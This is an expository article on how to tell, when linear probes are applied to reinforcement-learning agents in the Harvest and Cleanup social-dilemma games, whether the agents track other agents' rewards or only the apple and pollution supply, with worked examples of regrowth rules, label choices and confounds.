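# Telling welfare-tracking from resource-tracking when probing agents in social-dilemma games

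## The games, the agents and what it means to probe for others' welfare

A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that predicts a chosen quantity from the internal activity of a neural network. Researchers who study cooperation among artificial agents can use one to investigate whether an agent tracks how well the agents around it are doing. They often train these agents in small video games about shared food, where everyone earns more when food is plentiful. A probe may therefore predict the others' earnings well even if the agent tracks only the amount of food.

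"Welfare" here means the reward that the game gives to agents other than the probed one over a stated period, whether or not those agents feel anything. The probed agent is welfare-tracking if some variable inside it follows the others' rewards even when food, positions, elapsed time and the agent's own prospects no longer predict them. It is resource-tracking if the variable follows the food supply, or the pollution that limits it, and predicts the others' rewards only because the two are usually correlated.

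### Agents that learn from reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At every time step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and training adjusts it towards actions that bring more reward in the long run. A reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is just below 1. If γ is 0.99, an apple a hundred steps away counts for 37% as much as an apple now. Many agents also learn a value function, which estimates their own future discounted reward from the current situation, so their networks contain this forecast by design.

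In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) model games with several such agents as partially observed Markov games. Each player sees only part of the game's state. All players act at once, their joint action and some chance determine the next state, and each player receives its own reward. In their experiments, five players each saw a 15-by-15 window of the map. Agents in such games usually can't observe one another's rewards, but Hughes and colleagues let theirs observe a smoothed version of every player's reward at every step. If a probe found others' rewards inside one of those agents, it would only be recovering information the agent had received as input.

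A sequential social dilemma is a game of this kind, played over many steps, in which individually rewarding behaviour leaves the group worse off. The formal definition sorts policies into cooperating and defecting ones and compares their average payoffs. Players must do better when all cooperate than when all defect, and a cooperator must do better among cooperators than among defectors. Players must also be tempted to defect, either from fear, if defecting yields more than cooperating when few others cooperate, or from greed, if it yields more when many do. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same conditions eight years later.

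### Harvest, Cleanup and Melting Pot

In Harvest, agents move around a map and get a reward of 1 for each apple they eat. Apples grow back faster where more uneaten apples remain nearby, and never grow back in an area where the agents have eaten them all. An episode lasts 1,000 steps. Each agent gains by eating quickly, but the group does better if everyone leaves enough apples for more to grow back.

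In Cleanup, apples grow in a field, but their growth depends on a body of water elsewhere on the map. Waste builds up in the water and slows the growth. Above a certain level of waste no apples grow, and every episode starts just above that level. Agents can clear the waste, but doing so earns no reward and keeps them away from the field. An agent does best by eating while others clean, but if every agent tries this, no apples grow and none of them eat.

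Hughes and colleagues tested whether both games are dilemmas by training agents under altered rules. In Harvest, they stopped some agents from picking apples where few remained, which forced restraint. In Cleanup, they removed some agents' ability to clean, which forced free-riding. The resulting payoffs met the definition of a social dilemma.

Agents can also fire a beam at one another, and its effect differs between versions of Harvest. In the version in *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026), a hit removes the target for 25 steps. In the version in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), firing lowers the shooter's reward by 1 and a hit lowers the target's by 50. "Others' reward" then combines apples with beam penalties. One hit cancels fifty apples, and in a measure built on squared errors it counts as much as 2,500 apples. Mohamed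 and colleagues trained a model to predict rewards in this game and found that the beam penalty dominated what it learned.

DeepMind's test suite Melting Pot standardized both games. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) splits each test into a substrate (the map, its objects and its physics) and a background population of co-players the tested agents have never met. The suite includes Clean Up and three versions of Commons Harvest: an open map, one with apples in rooms that a single player can defend, and one where the rooms take two players to defend. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 substrates and 250 test scenarios. In all of them, agents see only a small window around themselves.

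The suite's rules let developers give agents privileged access to co-players' rewards during training, for instance as extra prediction targets that shape the network's internal representations, but these rewards are unavailable in the test scenarios. Two agents that behave alike may therefore differ in whether they had access to others' rewards during training, so a probing study needs to report which kind of agent it used.

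### How a linear probe works

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) distinguishes the original model, which researchers have already trained for some task, from the probe, which they train afterwards on the model's internal representations. To probe a Harvest agent, researchers might freeze it and let it play 500 episodes. At every step they would record the activations of one layer, a list h of several hundred numbers, along with a label y from the game's log, such as the reward that the other agents collect over the next 50 steps. On 400 of the episodes they would fit a weight for each activation and a constant b, so that the weighted sum w·h + b comes as close as possible to y. They would then apply the same weights and constant to the remaining 100 episodes and compare predictions with labels.

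Each episode has to go entirely into either the training set or the test set. Neighbouring steps of an episode are nearly identical, so splitting the steps at random would put near-copies of the test data into the training set.

For a numerical label the usual score is R², the share of the label's variance that the prediction explains:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations of y from its mean)

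A perfect prediction scores 1 and a constant guess at the mean scores 0. Anything worse than that guess scores below 0, which happens easily on new episodes. For a yes-or-no label, such as whether a given agent eats an apple on this step, researchers often report accuracy, the share of correct predictions.

Such probes work on reinforcement learning agents. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applied linear probes to an agent that solves box-pushing puzzles, and decoded from its activations which squares it would step onto and which way it would push the boxes. The study compared the probes with a baseline to see how much of their success came from the agent rather than from the probes' own learning. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) decoded past and future positions from an agent foraging alone, and a single decoder worked in many different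 arenas. Decoding fell to chance when the researchers removed a side task that trained the agent to predict its position. What a probe can find depends heavily on what training leads the network to represent. An agent trained in Harvest only on its own apples has no side task that involves other agents' apples.

A good score shows that a simple probe can extract the quantity from the activations, but not that the agent uses it. Belinkov treats this as a main limitation of probing, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still urge care in drawing conclusions from the presence of information in a network.

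### Which rewards, over which steps

"Others' welfare" can stand for several different labels, and a probe's score depends a great deal on the choice. The narrowest is one other agent's reward at the current step. A broader one adds up that agent's reward over the next k steps. A third looks backwards, at a running total in which old rewards fade:

e(t) = γλ · e(t−1) + r(t)

Hughes and colleagues introduced this trace because players receive rewards on different steps, so comparing their rewards at any single step means little. Demir and colleagues set λ to 0.9 and γ to 0.99, so the trace decays by a factor of 0.891 each step. An apple's contribution to the trace falls to half after six steps and to a tenth after twenty.

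Backward and forward labels can differ on which agents are doing well. As Mohamed and colleagues point out, a backward trace makes an agent that has just cleaned the river look worse off than the rest, although apples will soon grow for it. A forward sum over the next 50 steps might rank the same agent near the top.

Each label also has a version for one agent and a version for the group, normally the mean over everyone except the probed agent. The mean can hide large differences between agents. When Mohamed and colleagues gave seven Harvest agents a benevolent preference based on the others' true rewards, the group's total rose to 657, against 211 for self-interested learners, but about 560 of it went to one agent. The worst-off agent's return fell from about 28 to below 1. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) distinguishes utilitarian welfare, the sum of all payoffs, from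 egalitarian welfare, the payoff of the worst-off player. Utilitarian welfare would rank the benevolent population higher, and egalitarian welfare would rank the self-interested one higher. In the benevolent population, a probe for the group mean would largely track how well one agent was doing.

The length of the window matters most when single rewards are rare, as they are here. The self-interested learners scored 211 points across seven agents and 1,000 steps, so each agent ate an apple on roughly 3% of its steps on average. The mean step at which they ate an apple was 46, so they must have eaten at least three quarters of the apples in the first 200 steps and few in the remaining 800. A probe that always predicted that a given agent would not eat on the current step would be right about 97% of the time, with an R² slightly below zero.

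An invented example shows how far the label alone can move the score. Suppose that an orchard is rich half the time and poor half the time, in long stretches. Each of six other agents eats an apple with probability 5% per step when the orchard is rich and 1% when it is poor, independently of the rest. Take a predictor that knows whether the orchard is rich and nothing else whatever about the other agents. Its R² would be:

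| Label | One other agent | Mean of six others |
|---|---|---|
| Reward at this step | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Fading trace of past reward (0.891 per step) | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| Sum over the next 50 steps | 0.41 | 0.81 |

The predictor has the same single fact in all six cases. Luck decides who eats on a given step, but it averages out over many steps and agents, while the state of the orchard persists. Real agents compete for the same apples, so their numbers will differ, but the pattern should hold wherever a shared and slowly changing supply drives everyone's income. Labels that use long windows and group means produce the highest scores, but they are also the easiest to predict from an agent that tracks resources.

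### A full orchard with two explanations

Thirty steps into an episode, a hypothetical Harvest agent stands at the edge of a patch thick with apples, with two other agents in view. A probe on its activations correctly predicts that the others will earn a lot over the next 50 steps. Four hundred steps later, the same agent stands on bare ground, and the probe correctly predicts that the others will earn almost nothing. Across a hundred held-out episodes, the probe's R² is 0.8.

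The network may hold an estimate of how the others will fare, or it may hold an estimate of how many apples are left, which helps it find its own food and which the probe's weights rescale into points for the others. Both accounts predict the same probe score. Held-out episodes cannot separate them, and neither would ten times as much data, because all the episodes come from the same game, with the same link between apples and earnings. The accounts make different predictions only when that link breaks, such as when the orchard is full but something keeps the others from eating.

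The apple account is more plausible at the outset because an agent's own reward depends on apples, so training directly encourages it to represent them. There is some, though weaker, pressure to represent the others' rewards, since every apple a neighbour eats leaves one fewer for the agent and slows regrowth nearby. Similar rival accounts are possible with other variables, since the others' positions, the time elapsed in the episode and the agent's own expected reward can each predict the others' income without representing it.

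In practice, probes do respond to things that tend to appear alongside the concept they are meant to detect. *Probing the Probes* (2025) collected images that falsely triggered concept probes in image models. The probe for "building" seemed to respond to sky, and the probe for "car" to roads and buildings.

A December 2026 search of preprints found no study that probes Harvest or Cleanup agents for others' rewards while controlling for the state of the resource, though it may have missed work published elsewhere. The closest interpretability study is a thesis, *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), which trains agents in Clean Up and other games to estimate human-readable facts, such as positions, and to choose their actions from those estimates alone. Overwriting an estimate then shows whether the agents' rewards depend on it. This is stronger evidence than a probe gives that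 agents use the information, but because they were trained to estimate these facts, it doesn't show that agents would learn to represent them without that training.

Mohamed and colleagues come closer to a probe in their Harvest experiments. They train a small layer on the features of an agent's policy network to predict that agent's own rewards, without altering the features, and run it on the other agents' observations and actions. The layer therefore shows how the network responds to another agent's view of the game, but not what the network represents when its own agent watches the other from across the map. The study aimed to improve cooperation and does not test whether apple supply alone would predict the same rewards.

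The evidence on how probes succeed and fail therefore comes from language models, image models, and single agents in puzzles and foraging tasks. Applying it to Harvest and Cleanup requires an argument that the findings transfer. The games do provide direct evidence of how apples, waste and rewards vary together.

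## How apple supply ties everyone's rewards together

An apple in Harvest is worth one point to whichever agent eats it, and until then it helps other apples grow nearby. Everyone's future rewards from an area therefore depend on how many apples are there now. The strength of this link depends on the regrowth rule, which differs between versions of the game, and on how the agents behave.

### The regrowth rule in Harvest

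At every step, each empty square where an apple can grow produces one with a probability that depends on how many apples are within two squares of it. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) used four probabilities, rising to 0.1 per step when more than four apples are nearby. Hughes and colleagues changed these values a year later, and Leibo and colleagues lowered them for Melting Pot. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a faster reimplementation of several Melting Pot games, kept the Melting Pot values.

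| Apples within two squares | 2017 version | 2018 version | Melting Pot and SocialJax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

Hughes and colleagues count distance in horizontal and vertical moves, while Leibo and colleagues measure it in a straight line. At a radius of two squares, both methods include the same twelve neighbouring squares, so only the probabilities differ.

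These differences are large where apples are scarce. An empty square with one apple nearby takes an average of 100 steps to grow a new apple in the 2017 version, 200 in the 2018 version and 1,000 in Melting Pot. With three apples nearby, the averages are 20, 20 and 40 steps. Overharvesting a patch therefore sets agents back only briefly under the 2017 rule, but under the Melting Pot rule they can lose most of an episode's growth. A measurement of how well apple density predicts rewards in one version may not hold in another.

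### One patch, from full to bare

*Should I tear down this wall?* (Kramár, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2020) uses Harvest maps built from plus-shaped patches of five squares. All five squares lie within two squares of one another, so when k apples remain in an isolated patch, every empty square has exactly k apples nearby. The patch then grows an average of (5 − k) · p(k) new apples per step, where p(k) is the regrowth probability for each empty square.

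Suppose that the agents eat the patch down to k apples at once and from then on eat every new apple as soon as it appears. At Melting Pot rates, the patch would yield:

| Apples left standing | New apples per step | Apples eaten in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 26 |
| 3 | 0.050 | 52 |
| 2 | 0.015 | 18 |
| 1 | 0.004 | 8 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 |

The agents earn the most here by leaving three apples standing, which brings them ten times as much as eating all five. Leaving the patch full brings them nothing, because apples only grow on empty squares. Growth, and therefore income, rises with the number of apples left standing up to three, then falls.

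The patch empties much faster than it regrows. An agent that eats one apple every two steps strips the patch in ten steps, and on average only about 0.2 apples grow back in that time. If the agent stops with one apple left, a second takes about 250 steps to appear, and the patch needs about 375 steps to refill. If it eats the last apple, nothing grows there for the rest of the episode.

A lone agent has no reason to take the last apple except near the end of the episode. Leibo and colleagues point out that when others are around, each agent has reason to take it before someone else does. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) describe the same incentive in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, where the eater keeps the whole benefit of an apple while all agents share the loss from slower regrowth. One agent eating an apple can thus end everyone's rewards from a patch,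 including those of agents who were nowhere near it but would have passed by later.

Kramár and colleagues softened this rule when they trained their agents, because standard learning methods did not produce sustainable play. If an apple had k others nearby and k was below three, an attempt to pick it failed with probability 2^−k. Attempts to pick the last apple in a patch therefore always failed, so agents could thin a patch but never empty it.

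Maps with the same number of apples can differ in how fast they grow new ones and how many patches can recover, depending on how the apples are arranged. Suppose a map has twelve plus-shaped patches and twelve apples. If four patches hold three apples each and the other eight are dead, the map grows 0.2 apples per step. If each patch holds one apple, it grows 0.048, less than a quarter as much. But the second map can still recover all twelve patches, while the first has permanently lost eight. An agent that represents the arrangement could therefore predict the other agents' income better than one that represents only the count, even if neither represents anything about the other agents.

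### From apples on the ground to the others' rewards

Every apple that an agent eats either stood on the map already or grew in the meantime. Over any window of k steps, this gives an exact equation:

others' apples = N(t) + G − N(t + k) − own apples

Here N(t) is the number of apples on the map at the start of the window, N(t + k) is the number at the end, and G is the number that grew in between. Leaving aside beam penalties, the left-hand side is the total reward of the other agents. The equation holds whatever the agents do, but how well N(t) predicts the left-hand side depends on their behaviour.

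If the agents eat every apple on the map within the window, N(t + k) is zero and G is small. The others' reward is then roughly the number of apples at the start, minus those the probed agent eats. Each extra apple at the start gives some agent an extra point, so the apple count also predicts rewards.

If the agents eat apples only as fast as the apples regrow, N(t) and N(t + k) cancel out. The others' reward is then G minus the probed agent's share, and the number of apples matters only through the regrowth rule. Because growth rises and then falls as the number of apples increases, two maps with different numbers of apples can yield the same total reward. If nobody eats, the others' reward is zero no matter how many apples there are.

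Kramár and colleagues tested how well the state of the game alone can predict rewards. They recorded about 200,000 episodes of each game and trained networks to predict how much more reward each player would collect by the end of the episode. The networks received the time, the contents of the map (including apples and, in Cleanup, waste), and each player's position, last action and last reward, but no information about the players' internal states.

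The best network's predictions had a root-mean-square error of about 27 points in Cleanup, where a player earned 314 per episode on average, and about 35 points in Harvest, where a player earned 117. The study does not give the variance of the rewards, so we can't convert these errors into an R². We also can't tell from them how much the apples contributed, since the networks received positions and time too. But they show that a network can learn to predict every player's rewards from the map and the players' visible behaviour, without using a player's internal activity.

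### Waste and growth in Cleanup

In Cleanup, apple growth depends only on the share of the river that waste covers, not on whether other apples are nearby. In the version by Hughes and colleagues, a new piece of waste appears with probability 0.5 at each step until waste covers 40% of the river, at which point apples stop growing.

The supplement to their paper gives the growth rule in a confusing form. For a "saturation x" of the river, apples appear with probability 0.125x. If x stands for the amount of waste, apples grow fastest in the dirtiest river and agents have no reason to clean. The main text has it the other way round: waste lowers the growth rate linearly, and apples stop growing when there is enough of it. Kramár and colleagues, who used the same game, also describe growth as falling linearly to zero at saturation, and Willis and colleagues put the cutoff in their version at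 40%. The intended rule is therefore most likely

growth probability = 0.125 · (1 − w / 0.4)

for a waste share w below 0.4, and zero above that. On this reading, x measures how far the river is from saturation.

Two later descriptions contain similar slips. Leibo and colleagues write that apples grow at a rate inversely related to the river's cleanliness, but then explain that pollution stops growth. Guo and colleagues give a formula with a depletion threshold and a restoration threshold, but they label the depletion threshold as the lower bound of the pollution range, which would make growth rise with pollution. The formula gives the intended rule if the depletion threshold is 0.4 and the restoration threshold is 0.

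Such a slip would not affect a linear probe, since its weights can be negative as easily as positive. But a researcher who rebuilt the game from the printed descriptions, or used the formula to calculate apple growth, would get the wrong answer at almost every level of pollution, and would have apples growing fastest when the river is saturated.

In a hypothetical river of 100 squares, 40 are dirty, just enough to saturate the river and stop apple growth. When an agent cleans 20 of them, the growth rate rises from zero to half its maximum everywhere in the field at once, and agents there earn rewards by eating the apples that appear. If nobody cleans again, waste returns at one square every two steps, so growth falls back to zero after about 40 steps. In that time, the field produces as many apples as it would in 10 steps at full growth, as long as the agents keep eating to make room for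 new ones.

Had the agent cleared all 40 squares, growth would have taken 80 steps to fall from its maximum to zero, and total growth would have equaled 40 steps at the maximum rate. Doubling the cleaning quadruples the apples because growth is faster and lasts longer. The others' future income is therefore a nonlinear function of how clean the river is now, even though the growth rate at each moment is linear in cleanliness.

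In Cleanup, the income of everyone in the field thus depends on one number, whereas Harvest agents in different parts of the map can depend on patches in very different states. Experiments by Kramár and colleagues are consistent with this. A third of the way through each Cleanup episode, they moved the existing waste to other parts of the river without changing its amount. The most helpful fixed direction raised the group's total reward by 29 points from a baseline of 1,570. Moving the apples within the field had no significant effect.

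Clean water does not help all agents equally, though. When Hughes and colleagues trained agents with a penalty for earning more than the others, groups of five settled into a pattern in which two agents consistently cleaned large amounts of waste. Low pollution there should predict high apple income for the agents who stay in the field, but much lower income for the cleaners. A probe for the group's mean reward would therefore mostly reflect the river's pollution level, which would be less useful for predicting one cleaner's reward.

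### The same game under different policies

Perolat and colleagues followed a group of self-interested Harvest agents through training and found three phases. In the first, which they call naivety, the agents moved almost at random and ate any apples they came across. Apples stayed plentiful for the whole episode, and the group's total was close to the highest it ever reached. This phase lasted about 900 episodes, while the agents slowly learned to head for places with more apples.

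In the next phase, called tragedy, the agents harvested apples too quickly for them to regrow and emptied the map about 500 steps into an episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when acting randomly. From about episode 1,500, in the phase called maturity, the group's total recovered and slightly passed its original level. The agents had learned to knock one another out of play for 25 steps at a time, so fewer of them harvested at once and the apples again lasted through the episode.

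The regrowth rule was the same in all three phases. What changed was how widely the number of apples varied within an episode, and R² is sensitive to this. Suppose that the others' mean reward over the next 50 steps rises by one point for every 20 apples on the map, and that luck adds variation with a standard deviation of one point. Then

R² = (s / 20)² / ((s / 20)² + 1)

where s is the standard deviation of the number of apples across the recorded steps. If the map goes from full to empty in every episode and s is 40, apples alone give an R² of 0.80. If the map stays well stocked and s is 5, they give 0.06. An apple predicts the same extra reward in both cases.

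The others' rewards should therefore be easiest to predict from apples during the tragedy phase, and the naive phase should be among the hardest. This is an inference from Perolat and colleagues' descriptions of the stock, since they did not measure the correlation. It could mislead anyone who probes an agent at several points in training. The probe's score could climb steeply around episode 900 because the orchard had started to collapse in every episode, even if the agent's representation of the others had not changed.

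The number of agents has a similar effect. Willis and colleagues trained Harvest agents in groups that grew from one to seven. With two to four agents, all five training runs kept the apples growing back. With five to seven, the agents quickly ate everything and nothing regrew. An agent playing alone got the highest total.

Identical training settings can produce opposite outcomes. In a further experiment, Willis and colleagues had seven agents share part of their rewards and gradually increased the share. When each agent kept 46% of its own reward, the group's total averaged 208 across the five runs, with a standard deviation of 231. Because the total can hardly go below zero, a spread that wide means some runs did far better than others. When each kept 29%, the mean was 540 and the standard deviation only 45. Near the tipping point, a study that probed agents from a single run could find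 a high or a low correlation between apples and rewards, depending on the random seed.

In Cleanup, how much the pollution level swings depends on how the agents divide the work. Before Willis and colleagues introduced reward sharing, three agents in a recorded group of seven cleaned the river at the start of the episode. All three left to eat once apples appeared, and they came back only after pollution had stopped apples from growing. The river in such a group alternates between clean and dirty, and the others' income should rise and fall with it. After training with shared rewards, one of the three cleaned full time and ate no apples. Steadier cleaning should reduce the swings, so pollution should explain less of the others' income.

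The full-time cleaner also shows why a study has to state which reward it uses as the label. The cleaner never entered the field to eat, so its reward before sharing was zero throughout. After sharing, its reward closely followed the apple supply because it received a fixed portion of whatever the others ate.

In Harvest: Open, the Melting Pot map without inner walls, Guo and colleagues trained one group of seven agents on individual rewards and another on a common reward, where every agent receives the same team signal. The individually rewarded group earned 67 points in total and left 0.91 apples on the map, while the common-reward group earned 420 and left 23.68. They also mixed agents from the two kinds of training and found that a single defector was enough to ruin the harvest.

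In the group with more apples, everyone's rewards are also higher, by a factor of six. Pooling recordings from both groups would give a high R² from this difference alone. A predictor could score well by detecting only whether the map was usually bare or usually stocked, without tracking any change in rewards within an episode. Scoring each group separately would reveal this.

### Two populations in which apples stop predicting rewards

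Completely selfish Cleanup agents often earn nothing. In the SocialJax version, seven agents trained on individual rewards earned a return of about zero. Guo and colleagues also trained agents with a target for how reward should be split between themselves and others. With the most self-interested target, the group earned 0.02 points per episode, or one apple every fifty episodes.

A probe has almost nothing to predict in such a group, because a hundred test episodes contain 100,000 steps and, on average, two apples. If nobody eats any, the labels have no variance, so R² divides by zero and is undefined. If somebody eats one or two, R² depends almost entirely on those few steps. Accuracy doesn't help either, since always predicting "nobody eats" would score about 99.998%. A low or undefined score here doesn't show what the agent represents, because a perfect welfare-tracking agent would get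 the same result.

Selfish training does not always lead to this outcome. The agents that Willis and colleagues trained on individual rewards cleaned the river because they started from a policy that had already learned to clean and harvest alone. They tended to let the river get dirtier than cooperative agents would before cleaning it, but they earned enough for a probe to have rewards to predict. A researcher can therefore avoid the problem by changing the training schedule while keeping the agents selfish.

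Harvest agents can also break the link between apple supply and reward by leaving too many apples uneaten. At the altruistic end of Guo and colleagues' scale, an agent's target is for all reward to go to others and none to itself. In a group of seven such agents, each has reason to leave apples for the others. In Harvest: Open, this group left 37.67 apples on the map, compared with 23.68 for the common-reward group, but earned 254.54 points to the common-reward group's 420. The regrowth rule adds to the loss because full patches grow no new apples.

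A straight line through the averages of the individually rewarded and common-reward groups rises by about 15.5 points for each apple left on the map. Extended to the altruistic group's 37.67 apples, it gives a rough estimate of 637 points in total, two and a half times what that group earned. A predictor that had learned "more apples, more reward" from the first two groups would therefore rank the altruistic group first of the three, when it actually came second.

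## What agents' positions and fields of view reveal

Everyone's rewards rise and fall with the apple supply, but at any given moment some agents earn more than others, largely because they are closer to apples. A probe that predicts a particular neighbour's reward may therefore be detecting only that the neighbour is standing near apples, which the probed agent can often see.

### Where an agent stands and what it earns

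A Cleanup agent earns nothing while it is at the river, but how much its position reveals about its future reward depends on how long it stays there. In an invented example, half of the agents are in the orchard at any time, where each eats an apple on 10% of steps, and the other half are at the river. A predictor that knows only which of the two places an agent is in now would have these R² values for that agent's reward:

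| Reward summed over | Agents never change places | Agents change places with probability 2% per step |
|---|---|---|
| This step | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 25 steps | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| 50 steps | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| 200 steps | 0.92 | 0.05 |

If agents move about, position predicts best over medium windows, because luck dominates short windows and agents leave before long ones end. If they stay put, the score keeps rising as the window lengthens. Hughes and colleagues saw groups in which two of five agents consistently did the cleaning, which is closer to the middle column. Willis and colleagues recorded selfish cleaners that left for the orchard once apples grew, which is closer to the right-hand column.

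In Harvest, an agent's distance from the apples limits what it can earn in the short term. An agent that moves one square per step and is ten squares from the nearest apple can't earn anything in the next nine steps. The other agent's short-term earnings therefore depend on the number of apples near it, which depends on both its position and the state of the orchard. A selfish agent has reason to represent this number, since a neighbour that is closer to an apple will probably get it first.

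Having the probe predict which of two neighbours will earn more, instead of how much each will earn, removes much of the effect of apple supply, because both harvest from the same orchard. But it doesn't remove the effect of position, which may then account for most of what remains.

### What an agent can see

Agents see an 11-by-11 window in Melting Pot and SocialJax, and a 15-by-15 window in the games of Hughes and colleagues. In the Harvest game of Perolat and colleagues, they see 20 squares ahead and 10 to each side. An agent can at best infer others' rewards from the apples that vanish under the agents it sees, unless researchers supply those rewards separately, as Hughes and colleagues did.

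An agent needs some form of memory to detect that an apple has vanished, because this takes at least two observations. The default networks of Perolat and colleagues had two hidden layers of 32 units and no memory, and they received one image at a time. Such a network can detect that a neighbour is beside an apple, but not that the neighbour has just eaten one. If a probe on the network predicted the neighbour's recent reward, the information would have to come from the present scene.

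A memoryless network is a useful comparison when the target takes several steps to observe. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) included one when it probed agents in the cooking game Overcooked for their partners' speed and competence.

The agents may also be unable to tell one another apart. In Perolat and colleagues' game, every player appears blue in its own view and red in everyone else's. A probe for "agent 4's reward" would then target information that the probed agent often has no way to get. "The reward of the nearest visible agent" is a fairer target.

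### Agents in and out of view

An agent may be unable to see most of the other agents at any moment. If six others are spread evenly over a hypothetical map of 400 squares, an 11-by-11 window contains fewer than two of them on average, and a 15-by-15 window contains between three and four. The smaller window would contain all six on fewer than one step in a thousand. A label that averages over the whole group can therefore depend mostly on agents that the probed agent can't see.

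Visibility can also predict reward by itself. In the Cleanup example with fixed places, suppose the probed agent is in the orchard and its window covers the orchard but not the river. Every agent in view is earning apples and every agent out of view is earning nothing, so knowing whether an agent is in view gives the same R² of 0.74 over 50 steps. If the probed agent is at the river, the relation reverses. Scoring visible and hidden agents separately removes this effect.

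A good score on visible agents is weak evidence of welfare-tracking, because the field of view already contains their positions and the apples around them. A stricter test compares neighbours that are equally far from equally many apples. If the probe still predicts which of them will eat, it is using information beyond the current layout, such as each neighbour's past behaviour.

The probed agent's current view doesn't show where hidden agents are. A probe could still score well on them by using apple supply, elapsed time or a memory of where each was last seen. If the probe's advantage over predictions from apple supply alone fades within a few steps of an agent leaving view, that advantage probably came from remembered position. It would be stronger evidence of welfare-tracking if the probe gave different predictions for two agents last seen at the same spot, one eating and the other idle.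 A poor score is weak evidence about welfare-tracking in general, since the probed agent may never have had the information it would need.

Scores for hidden targets can be low even when training encourages a network to represent them. *SkyNet* (2026) probed a card-playing system for seven features of the game and separated the hidden ones from those at least partly observable. Its best representation, trained with extra prediction tasks, reached an R² of 0.168 for the sum of the opponent's hidden cards and 0.076 for the sum of the system's own. The other two representations failed to score above zero on both.

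### Plenty of apples and no reward

Ordinary play includes moments when apples are plentiful and some agents still earn nothing. For example, in Perolat and colleagues' game, an agent hit by the beam loses no points, but it is out of play for 25 steps and can't eat, however many apples there are. Agents first learned to use the beam when apples were scarce and later used it when apples were more and more plentiful, so well-trained groups should provide the most useful cases.

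The beam can also keep agents away from apples for much longer. When Perolat and colleagues gave it to only one of twelve agents, that agent took over a territory and kept the apples there growing, while the others stripped most of the remaining map. The agent would see plenty of apples from inside its territory while the others had little left to eat.

Walls had a similar effect even when all twelve agents had the beam. On maps whose regions had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard a region took most of the rewards for a long stretch of training. Its lead eventually faded where the regions were equally productive, but persisted where one was richer than the rest. On maps with more entrances or no inner walls, learning first brought no such advantage. Similar periods of unequal rewards may occur on the Melting Pot and SocialJax map whose rooms a single agent can defend.

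A removed agent is off the map and an excluded one is away from the apples, so neither case separates reward from position. Agents that choose not to eat provide a better test, because they can stand right beside an apple without eating it. Guo and colleagues found that agents trained on a common reward tended to hold back when a self-interested agent was present.

| Moment | Where the other agent is | Apples it eats meanwhile | What stops predicting its reward |
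|---|---|---|---|
| The beam has removed it | Off the map | None | Apple supply |
| A guard keeps it out of a rich area | Away from the apples | Few or none | Apple supply |
| It holds back from eating | Beside apples | Few or none | Apple supply and position |

The label in the last case has to count the apples that the agent eats itself, not the common reward.

A researcher would train the probe on ordinary steps and keep these moments for testing, because otherwise the probe could learn that a missing agent earns nothing. The researcher would then match each beam hit with a step that had about as many apples, at about the same point in an episode, where a neighbour stood in the same place but was not hit. A probe that relies on apple supply should give the same prediction in both cases. If neighbours in that place usually earn two points over the next 25 steps, a probe that follows their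 reward should predict about two points less after the hit.

The label's window should start when the beam hits an agent and last no more than 25 steps, because a longer window includes rewards from after that agent returns to the game. The probed agent also needs to have seen the hit or fired the beam itself. Even then, the probe's prediction may be lower only because one fewer agent is standing by the apples.

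For agents that hold back, the researcher would match on the number of apples in the patch as well as on distance, since agents are most likely to hold back when few apples remain. Matching on both leaves fewer usable cases, but a drop in the prediction would be harder to explain by position. The version by Hughes and colleagues has no removal cases, because its beam fines the target but leaves it in play.

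### Probes for other agents' goals

The closest published experiments probe for where another agent is going, not what it will earn. They have the same problem, because an agent's position often reveals its destination.

In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018), Matiisen, Labash and colleagues trained three agents to cover three landmarks, one each. Each agent observed its own velocity and position and the relative positions of the landmarks and the other two agents, 14 numbers in all. After training, the researchers recorded 4,000 episodes of 25 steps and fitted a separate linear probe at each step to predict which landmark another agent would occupy at the end. Probes on the first hidden layer were right 50–70% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

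In one training run, an agent ended up at the same landmark in 99% of the episodes in which the group covered all three, so a probe could score well by always giving the same answer. The researchers therefore tested the probes on agents whose order was shuffled in every training episode, which kept them from settling into fixed roles. A Cleanup agent that always cleans creates the same problem, because a probe can learn that this agent earns nothing, and so predict its reward without using anything the probed agent has observed.

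*Do Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Model Intentions?* (2022), an extended version of the study, reports that probes on the first hidden layer were 55–80% accurate, while linear probes on the 14 observed numbers stayed close to chance. It concludes that the network had transformed its observations in a way that made the other agents' intentions more explicit.

That conclusion is compatible with a network that represents only distances. As the 2022 version notes, a linear probe can't calculate which landmark is closest to an agent from their coordinates, and a guess that each agent goes to the nearest landmark may explain why the probes beat chance at the very first step. The fair comparison is therefore with a decoder that receives the positions and can calculate distances. Neither version reports one, but its score at the last step is easy to estimate. By then each agent counted in the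 analysis is at its final landmark, so picking the nearest one should be right almost every time. The probes never got much above 80%, so near the end of an episode, positions alone would predict the others' goals better than the hidden layer did.

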